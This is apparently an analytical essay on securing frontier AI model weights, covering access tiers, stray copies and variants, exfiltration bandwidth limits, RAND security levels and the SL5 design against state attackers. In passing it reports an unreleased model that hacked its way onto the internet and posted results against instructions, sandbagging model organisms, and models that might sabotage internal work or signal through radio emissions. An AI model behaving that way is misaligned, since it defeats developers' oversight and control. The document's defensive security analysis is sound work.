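The US government has not banned open weights. In 2024 the NTIA concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting them, but recommended that the government build the ability to monitor models and act as they improved. Özcan and colleagues think waiting for clear evidence of harm would be a mistake, because the dangerous weights would already be in circulation by then. They want a tiered approach in which developers publish a model only if they have credible evidence that they can control its risks.

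Toh and Jain propose three tiers of access. Small models for teaching would be open to everyone. Models for research and business could be open at the lower end, while stronger ones might require registration and identity checks. Nobody could download the weights of a frontier model, and only vetted organisations could use it, with full records of who did what. A regulator or independent testing body would assign each model to a tier based on its capability, autonomy, field, intended use and safety record. The highest tier indicated by any of these would apply, so calling a powerful model educational wouldn't put it in the lowest tier.

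The scheme is unclear about whether a model could ever move down a tier. Toh and Jain describe their top tier as models "at or near the frontier". On that definition, today's best model would become eligible for download once newer ones were far enough ahead, even if it could still help someone make a weapon. But they also want tests of dangerous capabilities to dominate the choice between the upper two tiers, which would keep the same model unpublished until society had better defences. The second approach is safer because the release of a better model doesn't make the older one less dangerous.

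Any such rule also has to cover nearly every capable developer. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish, with minimal testing, the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. If an American regulator kept a biology model unpublished and a foreign company released an equivalent four months later, the rule would have delayed public access by only those four months. In the worked example, that delay is worth $20 billion, and defenders could use the time to prepare. Once the foreign model was public, the American developer could move its own model down a tier.

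## Which copies and variants share a model's tier

A developer that moves a model up or down a tier has to know which files the decision covers. One model can exist as dozens of files. During training, the developer regularly saves snapshots of the weights, called checkpoints, so that a crash doesn't ruin the whole run. The last checkpoint before safety training is a complete model that hasn't been trained to refuse requests. Researchers later make versions without refusals for testing, versions fine-tuned for particular jobs, and compressed versions that need less computing power. They may also use the model's answers to train a smaller one. Cloud hosts and some customers hold copies too.

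If the developer guards only the main file well, a thief can take one of the others.

### Forgotten copies

RAND considered five environments in which a model needs protection: training, research on the trained model, the developer's own use, public use through an API, and on-premises deployment, where another organisation runs the model independently. A developer might keep separate copies for several of these.

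RAND warns that extra copies may be less secure than the main one. Some are deliberate, such as backups or researchers' working copies that the security team doesn't know about. Others are left over by accident, including old checkpoints and temporary copies that nobody deleted. RAND's examples involve other kinds of data. Attackers exploited backups of Uber's user data stored in a less secure system, and someone stole a laptop on which a government employee kept personal data on 17.5 million veterans and serving troops.

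Suppose a developer has four copies of the earlier biology model, each with an independent 2 percent chance of being stolen each year. The chance that at least one is stolen in a year is about 8 percent. A forgotten fifth copy with a 10 percent chance of theft raises this to 17 percent. If a theft would do $50 billion of harm, the forgotten copy adds about $4.6 billion a year of expected harm, and deleting it costs almost nothing.

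From SL2 upwards, RAND's storage rules apply to every copy, and the company must either block unauthorised copying or regularly search its network for stray files. At SL3, researchers can't make extra copies themselves. Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each new copy of the full weights.

### Which variants keep the dangerous ability

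An exact copy belongs in the same tier as the original. For an altered version, the developer must check whether it still has the original's dangerous capabilities and whether it is easier to steal.

| Version | Does it keep the dangerous ability? | Is it easier to steal? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early checkpoint | Perhaps not | Yes, if nobody tracks it |
| Late checkpoint, before safety training | Probably, and without refusals | Yes, if nobody tracks it |
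| Refusal-free test version | Yes | Depends on how many researchers use it |
| Fine-tuned version | Usually, and it may be better at some tasks | Yes, if a less secure customer or host has it |
| Compressed version | Mostly | Yes, the file is smaller |
| Distilled model | Depends on what it learned from the larger model | Yes, the file may be far smaller |

A sensible rule is that a variant keeps the tier of the model it came from unless tests show that the dangerous ability is gone. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as with a new model. Using the figures for the earlier biology model, a developer would need to be at least 95 percent confident that a variant was harmless before moving it to a lower tier.

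A lower test score isn't enough to put a compressed copy of a model in a lower tier. RAND notes that models compressed to only four bits (half a byte) per weight perform decently. Suppose a full model succeeds at a dangerous task in 40 percent of attempts and a compressed version in 30 percent. Over five attempts, the full model succeeds at least once 92 percent of the time and the compressed one 83 percent, a difference a thief would hardly notice.

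Fine-tuning can also hide an ability without removing it. A version trained to answer billing questions might do badly on a biology test, but a little more training could bring the skill back. Testers should try that extra training before they clear the model. They should be especially careful with "model organisms", which researchers train to misbehave so they can study the behaviour. *Closing the AI Security Gap* includes models that sandbag in this group, and such a model could fail a test of dangerous abilities because its developer trained it to underperform.

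Early checkpoints often lack the ability, but proving this may take more work than it saves. The developer can usually delete them after the training run or keep them in the same secure storage as the finished model.

Distilled models are the most likely to qualify for a lower tier. A small model trained only on a larger model's answers to billing questions may contain very little knowledge about pathogens, but one trained on the larger model's answers to hacking problems could retain much of that model's hacking skill.

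Some variants need a higher tier than the original. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-5.4 Cyber to be better at security work than GPT-5.4, whereas it trained GPT-5.5 Cyber mainly to refuse less. Developers also train some models on hazardous material, such as biological data, to find out how dangerous they could become. Anyone who stole one of these would get skills that might otherwise require specialists and scarce data.

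### File size and transfer time

Suppose a developer caps the connection out of its secure cluster at 10 megabits a second. A model with a trillion one-byte weights is one terabyte, or eight trillion bits, so copying it out takes 800,000 seconds, or about nine days. Copying out a 10-gigabyte distilled model takes 8,000 seconds, or a little over two hours.

If the security team needs a day to notice and stop the transfer, the thief gets about 11 percent of the large model but all of the small one. The cap therefore protects large models far better than small ones.

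The large model's advantage is smaller than its file size suggests, because a thief may not need the whole file. Many models use a "mixture of experts", in which different groups of weights handle different inputs. RAND warns that even part of such a model, perhaps 25 percent, might provide dangerous capabilities.

| What the thief takes | Size | Time at 10 megabits a second |
| --- | --- | --- |
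| Full model, one byte per weight | 1 terabyte | 9.3 days |
| Full model, four bits per weight | 500 gigabytes | 4.6 days |
| A quarter of the four-bit version | 125 gigabytes | 28 hours |
| Distilled model | 10 gigabytes | 2.2 hours |

The developer could tighten the small model's cap to 100 kilobits a second, so that the 10-gigabyte file would also take nine days to leave. That would allow about 2,000 words of answers a second, plenty for a research team but too little for a popular product. RAND's example limit for SL4, 5 percent of the weights a year, would allow the small model fewer than three words a second.

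Fixed allowances have the opposite problem. Under RAND's SL3 quota of one gigabyte per person per month, 50 researchers could together remove the small model in six days. Even the SL5 limit of 50 gigabytes a month from an isolated network is five times the size of the model, although several people would have to approve each transfer. RAND acknowledges that limits on outgoing data "may cease to be tenable" if much smaller models become dangerous.

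A small dangerous model therefore depends more on other controls, such as an interface that returns only text and a ban on portable storage near the machines. The developer should also want stronger evidence before moving a small variant down a tier. If small size doubled the chance of theft at both security levels in the biology example, the upgrade would prevent $8 billion of expected harm a year instead of $4 billion. The upgrade would then be worth buying if the variant had more than a 2.5 percent chance of being dangerous, instead of 5 percent.

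### Refusal-free and unreleased versions

While a model is on its developer's own systems, a version without refusals is more dangerous than the public one. A dishonest employee or an intruder who can run it may get help with a weapon without copying any weights. With the public version, they would also have to get past its refusals and any outside filters. Researchers need refusal-free versions to find out what a model can do, so a company can't simply delete them all, but it can restrict who uses them and monitor every session. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, sufficiently capable models should have no separate interface that avoids the usual limits or monitoring.

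Internal versions have already caused harm outside the company that developed them. *Internal AI deployments have people worried*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both without guardrails. Another unreleased OpenAI model hacked its way onto the internet and posted its benchmark results on GitHub, although OpenAI had told it to keep them private. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring hadn't covered every training and inference run in which models used tools, and said it had expanded the monitoring.

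The difference between the refusal-free and ordinary versions mostly disappears once a thief has the weights because, as Thiergart points out, the thief can remove the safety fine-tuning. Suppose one thief in ten would fail to remove it and so cause no harm. If theft of the refusal-free version did $50 billion of expected harm, theft of the ordinary one would do $45 billion. Both figures are far above the $2.5 billion at which the earlier upgrade paid for itself, so both versions need that upgrade.

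Putting only the refusal-free version at a higher security level wouldn't stop a determined thief, who could steal the ordinary version and retrain it not to refuse. The extra protection should mainly prevent people from misusing the refusal-free version on the company's machines.

An unreleased model is a different case if it's more capable than anything the company has released, because a thief couldn't match it by lightly retraining a released model. If a public equal appears four months after release, then by the earlier figures a theft would cause $20 billion in harm on release day and $35 billion three months before it. The model therefore needs its strongest protection before release. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* calls unreleased weights "paramount to protect", though the reason it gives is that they are core intellectual property.

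*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes that any internal model riskier than the company's best public one should by default be protected against OC4 attackers (roughly SL4). This is a good default for a more capable unreleased model. Few people use it, so strict limits on outgoing data would be less disruptive than for a public service. The proposal is less convincing for a refusal-free version of a model that the company already hosts at SL3, because a thief could more easily steal the hosted version and get almost the same abilities.

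### Copies at hosts and customers

A cloud host with a copy of the weights should meet the same standard as the developer, since breaches can happen at a host, as the Fireworks breach did. At SL3, RAND requires any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach the company's sensitive materials to meet the company's own standard. The machines that store the weights can't be shared with other organisations.

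Outside partners can create risk even when they don't hold the weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began. The group reportedly gained use of the model, which is much less serious than taking its weights because Anthropic could still cut off access.

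On-premises copies are the hardest to protect because the customer controls the building and the machines. Until someone builds the sealed devices that RAND proposes for SL5, a developer should supply on-premises copies only to customers that can meet the model's tier. A hospital with SL2 security could run a distilled model that showed no dangerous abilities in testing, but it shouldn't get the biology model.

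Even if every customer matches the developer's security, that may not be enough when many customers have copies. If ten customers each have an independent 2 percent chance of theft in a year, the chance that a thief gets at least one copy that year is 18 percent. The developer should therefore limit the number of copies as well as set a security standard for each.

### What SB 53 and company policies cover

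California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), doesn't define "unreleased". It could mean weights that the company hasn't published, which would include those of every closed-weight model, or the weights of models that customers can't use yet. The first reading makes more sense, because under the second the duty would end when a model launched, even though stealing its weights would still be dangerous. Either way, the duty probably covers a refusal-free version of a public model, because the company never released that version.

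SB 53 also covers fine-tuned versions of a covered model, because its compute threshold counts later fine-tuning, but it can miss distilled versions. A theft of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury, or to other harm from a catastrophic risk. A company whose refusal-free model was stolen might therefore have nothing to report until someone used it to cause such harm.

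*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from the first half of 2026, finds that company policies also barely address variants. It describes OpenAI's rule that Critical models need extra safeguards during development as an apparent exception, but finds the details vague or missing. The rule could also miss a variant that nobody tests, or one that is riskier than the public model but not clearly Critical. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report includes an inventory of internal models, but it appears to group variants under the main model's name. The entry for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, doesn't show how many refusal-free versions existed. The essay recommends that companies list all their internal models and automatically screen each one to decide whether it needs full testing.

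OpenAI has since moved closer to a rule that variants inherit their model's tier. In August 2026 it required its strictest security for all work involving Astra or its cyber models, and for other cyber-related work. OpenAI didn't explain in its announcement what evidence it would require before a compressed or distilled version of Astra could move to a lower tier.

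## Whether any weights need protection against states

Most models with dangerous abilities would add little to what a major government can already do. A state that wants biological weapons can recruit leading specialists, and a large intelligence agency already employs skilled hackers. A model that automates AI research is different, because a government with enough chips could use it to build better models than anyone else has. The case for a top tier, with protection against the world's best-resourced spies, depends mainly on this ability.

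### What a state could do with an automated researcher

Unlike a stolen biology model, whose abilities stay as they were when it was stolen, an automated researcher can produce successors. DeepMind warns that these could soon pass every other threshold in its policy.

Suppose a state's models are 12 months behind the leading developer's, and both sides progress at the same speed. In a year, the state will reach the developer's current level. If it instead steals a model that doubles its pace of research, it starts at that level and makes two years of progress in the next year. The theft puts it two years ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

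This assumes that the state has about as many chips as the developer, which few governments could manage. But the danger extends beyond AI, and Anthropic's threshold includes models that automate research in energy, robotics and weapons development, where fast progress could upset the balance of power between countries. For now Anthropic tests only for AI research, which probably suits current models best and is easier to assess.

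A model doesn't belong in the top tier just because it is useful to researchers. When Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, it reasoned that the danger from a model able to do a junior researcher's job generally didn't depend on someone stealing it. Anthropic was more worried that such a model might sabotage work inside the company.

Nevo wants the option of SL5 for a different reason: the American economy and armed forces are coming to depend on AI. He cites a rise of almost 1,200 percent, to $4.6 billion, in the value of AI-related federal contracts in the year to August 2023. The share of companies using AI in their cyber defences rose from 17 to 55 percent between May 2023 and August 2024.

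Nevo's argument is strong, but dangers such as his wartime backdoor mostly call for protection against tampering and sabotage. The same danger would apply to an open-weight model that the army relied on, even though nobody needs to steal one. The argument about AI research better supports a tier that guards against theft.

### SL4 or SL5?

Anthropic and DeepMind both recommend about SL4 for a model that fully automates AI research. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues instead lists a company approaching that level of automation as a primary use case for SL5.

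RAND's definitions support the draft. SL4 isn't meant to stop a state's top-priority operations, and a government that understood what an automated researcher was worth would presumably make stealing it a top priority. Anthropic also wants developers to show that theft wouldn't significantly increase the risk of a catastrophe, even from groups backed by the most powerful states. SL4 looks too low to meet that standard, but Anthropic may have chosen it because nobody yet knows how to reach SL5.

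It isn't clear that SL5 would be enough either. A reasonable goal might be an 80 to 90 percent chance that China would fail to steal the weights over two years, even if it made the theft one of its top three national priorities. That works out to a 5 to 11 percent chance of theft per year. A sceptic would point out that a state's top three priorities include its own survival, and that governments spend far more on those than the $1 billion RAND allows for its strongest class of attack. No company could expect such good odds against an effort on that scale. A company could also have the wrong security rules, even if it enforced them perfectly.

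Protection that often fails can still be worth buying, even though the sceptic is probably right about the odds. Suppose a theft would do $1 trillion of harm and SL5 would cost $10 billion a year. SL5 would be worth its cost if it cut the yearly chance of theft by more than one percentage point. A cut from 30 to 25 percent, for example, would prevent $50 billion of expected harm a year. If a theft would do only $100 billion of harm, SL5 would have to cut the chance by more than ten points, so the sceptic's doubts would matter much more.

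Slower research could be a bigger drawback of SL5 than its cost. Thiergart and colleagues don't estimate how much SL5 would cost or how far it would slow a developer down, and both figures are essential to deciding whether to use it. Suppose a developer is 12 months ahead of a hostile state and has a 30 percent chance of losing that lead to theft within a year. Its expected lead at the end of the year is 8.4 months. If SL5 slowed its research by 20 percent, the lead would shrink to 9.6 months over the year even without a theft. SL5 would then have to reduce the chance of theft to below 12.5 percent to improve the expected lead.

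A permanent slowdown of that size would use up the whole lead in five years. This is a good reason to prepare for SL5 but not turn it on until a model needs it, as Nevo and the SL5 Task Force both recommend.

### Building SL5 in time

RAND judged SL5 impossible in 2024. Nevo writes that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a capable state's top-priority operations. The forum post *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that SL5 could take five years of research and development.

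The task force's target of 2028 or 2029 may be too late. The draft standard cites OpenAI's expectation that it will have automated researchers by 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the non-profit that hosts the group, predicts that without a change of course SL5 probably won't arrive before AI can automate research. Activating SL5 would then take another three to six months, so a developer that waited until its model crossed the threshold could leave the weights exposed to states for half a year.

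The draft's design starts with a network that has no connection to the outside world. Smaller "weight enclaves" inside the network hold the protected weights. Only code that has passed testing and is cryptographically signed can run in an enclave, so a researcher couldn't type a quick command and see what the model did. The model could still design experiments, which would run in confined environments elsewhere on the network.

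The hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. To stay under the limit, a company could remove the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or send only a short plan for a weaker model to carry out. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that, like RAND's limits, this one would fail if a small model became dangerous enough to need this protection.

The design suits a company whose AI does most of the research better than it suits a present-day AI business, because the closed network has no public users. Thiergart and colleagues expect that by the time such companies exist, a developer will earn more from its model's research than from selling access to the model. If they're wrong, SL5 would require a company to keep its best model off the market, though it could still sell a weaker one from outside the network.

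Other parts of the design show why the work has to start early:

- Chips must block sequences of operations that are harmless one at a time but leak data when combined. Current chips can't do this.
- Shielded racks must cut radio emissions by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. This is partly because an advanced model might send messages by varying its emissions.
- At least two people with the highest of five internal clearances must be present in the most sensitive areas. They accept intensive monitoring and limits on their later jobs.

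Money alone won't solve every problem on the list. A state could plant poisoned examples in public training data, and no known method reliably catches them. Companies can vet staff using only sources that private employers can lawfully use, which may not be enough to find a spy. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether the planned monitoring is feasible under privacy laws in California and Illinois, or how to screen foreign staff to an equivalent standard. They also ask whether it means much for a company's own security chief to certify its buildings.

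Attackers will have improved by 2029 too. According to *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony from the Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, AI agents can now find new software flaws on their own. That could quickly increase the number of unknown flaws that RAND's eight layers of protection have to withstand. Defenders can use the same agents, but Nevo expects them to be slower because they have to test and approve changes first. A company that meets RAND's 2024 benchmark in 2029 might therefore still be vulnerable to the attackers the benchmark was written to stop.

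SL4 is easier to reach than SL5 because it doesn't require complete isolation, and a developer could start with one small cluster for internal research. SL4 wouldn't be enough against a top-priority operation, but it would stop many others while the developer built SL5.

### Anthropic's plans and its advice

Anthropic used to promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. In February 2026, it separated what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it listed SL4 as a recommendation for the whole industry.

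Its own plan for models that automate research is to pay for "moonshot" projects in security, which would look for unconventional ways to stop the best-resourced attackers. It also plans to log all critical AI development work in one place and use AI to search the logs for threats. It doesn't promise to reach any particular security level.

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused to build protections while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this hadn't happened yet but was likely enough to plan for.

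An example supports this reasoning. Suppose five developers each have an automated researcher, and each has a 20 percent yearly chance of losing it to a hostile state. The chance that the state gets at least one is 67 percent. If one developer cuts its own risk to 5 percent, that chance falls only to 61 percent. If all five do so, it falls to 23 percent.

But the first company to build an automated researcher can't blame its rivals' weak security, because for a time no rival will have a comparable model to steal. Anthropic has committed to delay development and deployment if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, though it can end the delay if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

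Two other commitments depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such models, or will soon have them, can make a strong safety case, it will match or exceed their protection and delay its own work if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay its own work.

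These terms do not cover the most likely case, a close race in which at least one competitor has poor security. If every developer adopted the terms, all could stay at SL3 without breaking a commitment. The second commitment is also hard to trigger, because companies keep the details of good security secret.

In Anthropic's defence, a promise to reach a level that nobody knows how to build is easy to break. In April 2026 the company also clarified that it might pause even when none of its three commitments requires it to. But besides pausing or giving advice, Anthropic could promise to have one small research cluster at SL4 by a stated date. This would slow the company far less than a pause, and outsiders could tell whether it had kept the promise.

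Anthropic also thinks developers under a credible, industry-wide safety regime wouldn't need to treat each other as threats to their weights. If OpenAI stole a model from Anthropic but had to use it under the same safeguards, the theft would be a commercial dispute and wouldn't make a catastrophe much more likely. By the same logic, a safety agreement that included China could lower the security level American developers need.

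A company or government that steals weights has already broken the rules, and it would probably hide the copy from inspectors. The idea makes sense only if inspectors can see what runs in each member's large data centres. Until they can, a developer should assume that a stolen model will run without safeguards.

### Leaked methods, copied answers and open models

A state could also build an equally good model without stealing any weights if it learned the developer's training methods, for example by recruiting a researcher. According to RAND, better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of performance by about a factor of three each year between 2012 and 2023. A state whose methods are a year out of date therefore needs about three times as much computing as the leader to train an equal model, though a single employee who disclosed the newer methods might remove much of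 that disadvantage.

Methods are much harder to guard than weights because they are in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and can be passed on in conversation. RAND's experts considered spying through people and other routes that don't involve hacking highly feasible for all five classes of attacker. Stopping the strongest two classes might mean restricting where researchers travel and whom they talk to. RAND expects these restrictions to disrupt work more than weight security does.

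Weight security still matters if the methods leak. A state that knows the methods needs chips and several months to train a model, but it can use stolen weights immediately. RAND also notes that weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, and an automated researcher could presumably rediscover others. RAND therefore treats weight security as the foundation and the protection of methods as an addition to it. It accepts that a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights.

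Automation could make methods easier to protect. If AI does most of the research inside a closed network, fewer people will know the results well enough to leak them. The SL5 draft covers research and software as well as weights.

Weight security also can't stop rivals from training on a model's answers, as OpenAI and Anthropic accuse Chinese companies of doing. This matters much less for an automated researcher on a closed network, because outsiders can't send it questions. The SL5 draft would protect the model's outputs too, in case a thief uses them for training. But a developer that sells access to its automated researcher gives up much of what SL5 would protect, because customers could train on its answers.

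A state might wait for someone to publish an equal model instead of stealing one, since the best open-weight models are only about four months behind. But a four-month lead matters more when AI is speeding up research, because at twice the normal pace it amounts to eight months of progress. A secure site would also protect each new model, so the state would stay behind for as long as the developer kept its lead. The argument for waiting is stronger if companies keep publishing models that can automate research.

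### Secrecy inside the company

Strong security can concentrate power. Under SL5, a small group would control a model that might do the work of thousands of researchers, and few others would see what the group asked it to do. An executive could use the model to gain an advantage over rivals, regulators or the government, and the people most likely to object might not have the clearance to find out.

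Until July 2026, Anthropic promised its unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises them only a minimally redacted version, explaining that some information may be too sensitive to share widely as the company grows. This is sensible protection against spies, but it means fewer people can challenge the company's conclusions.

Good security can also limit insiders. Thiergart and colleagues would require two people to approve critical operations on protected models, so no executive could copy one alone. The activity logs that Anthropic plans could reveal misuse by staff as well as theft by outsiders. Giving outside evaluators access to those logs and letting them report to a regulator would help.

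A company can keep a model's weights secret without hiding what the model can do. It could publish test results, how many people have access, and what it generally uses the model for. This information would not help a spy much, and it would let the public know that the model exists.

### What a government would do and who would pay

A company can't do all of this alone. Governments can check job applicants against intelligence files, warn companies about spies and supply equipment that isn't for sale. For example, the NSA certifies network encryption devices to a higher standard than the SL5 draft requires, but only government bodies and their contractors can get them. RAND and the task force both think companies may need government help to reach the highest levels.

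Nevo proposes a sprint led by the White House. The research agency DARPA would develop ways to rewrite insecure software, which matters because a leading AI company can have billions of lines of code. The NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would attack important AI systems every quarter with the methods a hostile state would use, including unknown software flaws and physical break-ins. Companies would have to fix critical problems quickly.

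The government would also build secure data centres, starting with a feasibility study and then small pilot sites that could run models but not train them. If a developer finished a model and then discovered how dangerous it was, it could move the model to a pilot site as an emergency measure. The pilot sites are probably the most useful part of the plan in the short term, since a site for one model is far easier to build than a site for a whole company.

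Full-scale sites would come later and cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and partnerships with companies would run them, as at the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Nevo doesn't explain how the government and the companies would split the cost.

On the earlier figures, the developer and taxpayers could split the cost of a site. Suppose it costs $40 billion to build, spread over five years, and $2 billion a year to run, for a total of $10 billion a year. It cuts the yearly chance of theft from 30 to 25 percent, preventing $50 billion of expected harm a year. If a tenth of that harm would fall on the developer, the site would save it $5 billion a year. The developer wouldn't build the site alone, but it could reasonably pay up to $5 billion a year, with taxpayers covering the rest.

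If four developers shared the site at the same total cost, each would pay $2.5 billion, less than it would save, so they might not need a subsidy. But a single break-in could expose four models, and each company would have to trust the site to keep its rivals away from its weights.

Government help carries its own risk. An agency that guards the country's most capable model is well placed to use it, and might want it for spying or weapons. Public money should therefore come with written limits on what officials may do with a model. The developer and the government should each hold part of the key to the weights, so that neither can copy the weights alone.
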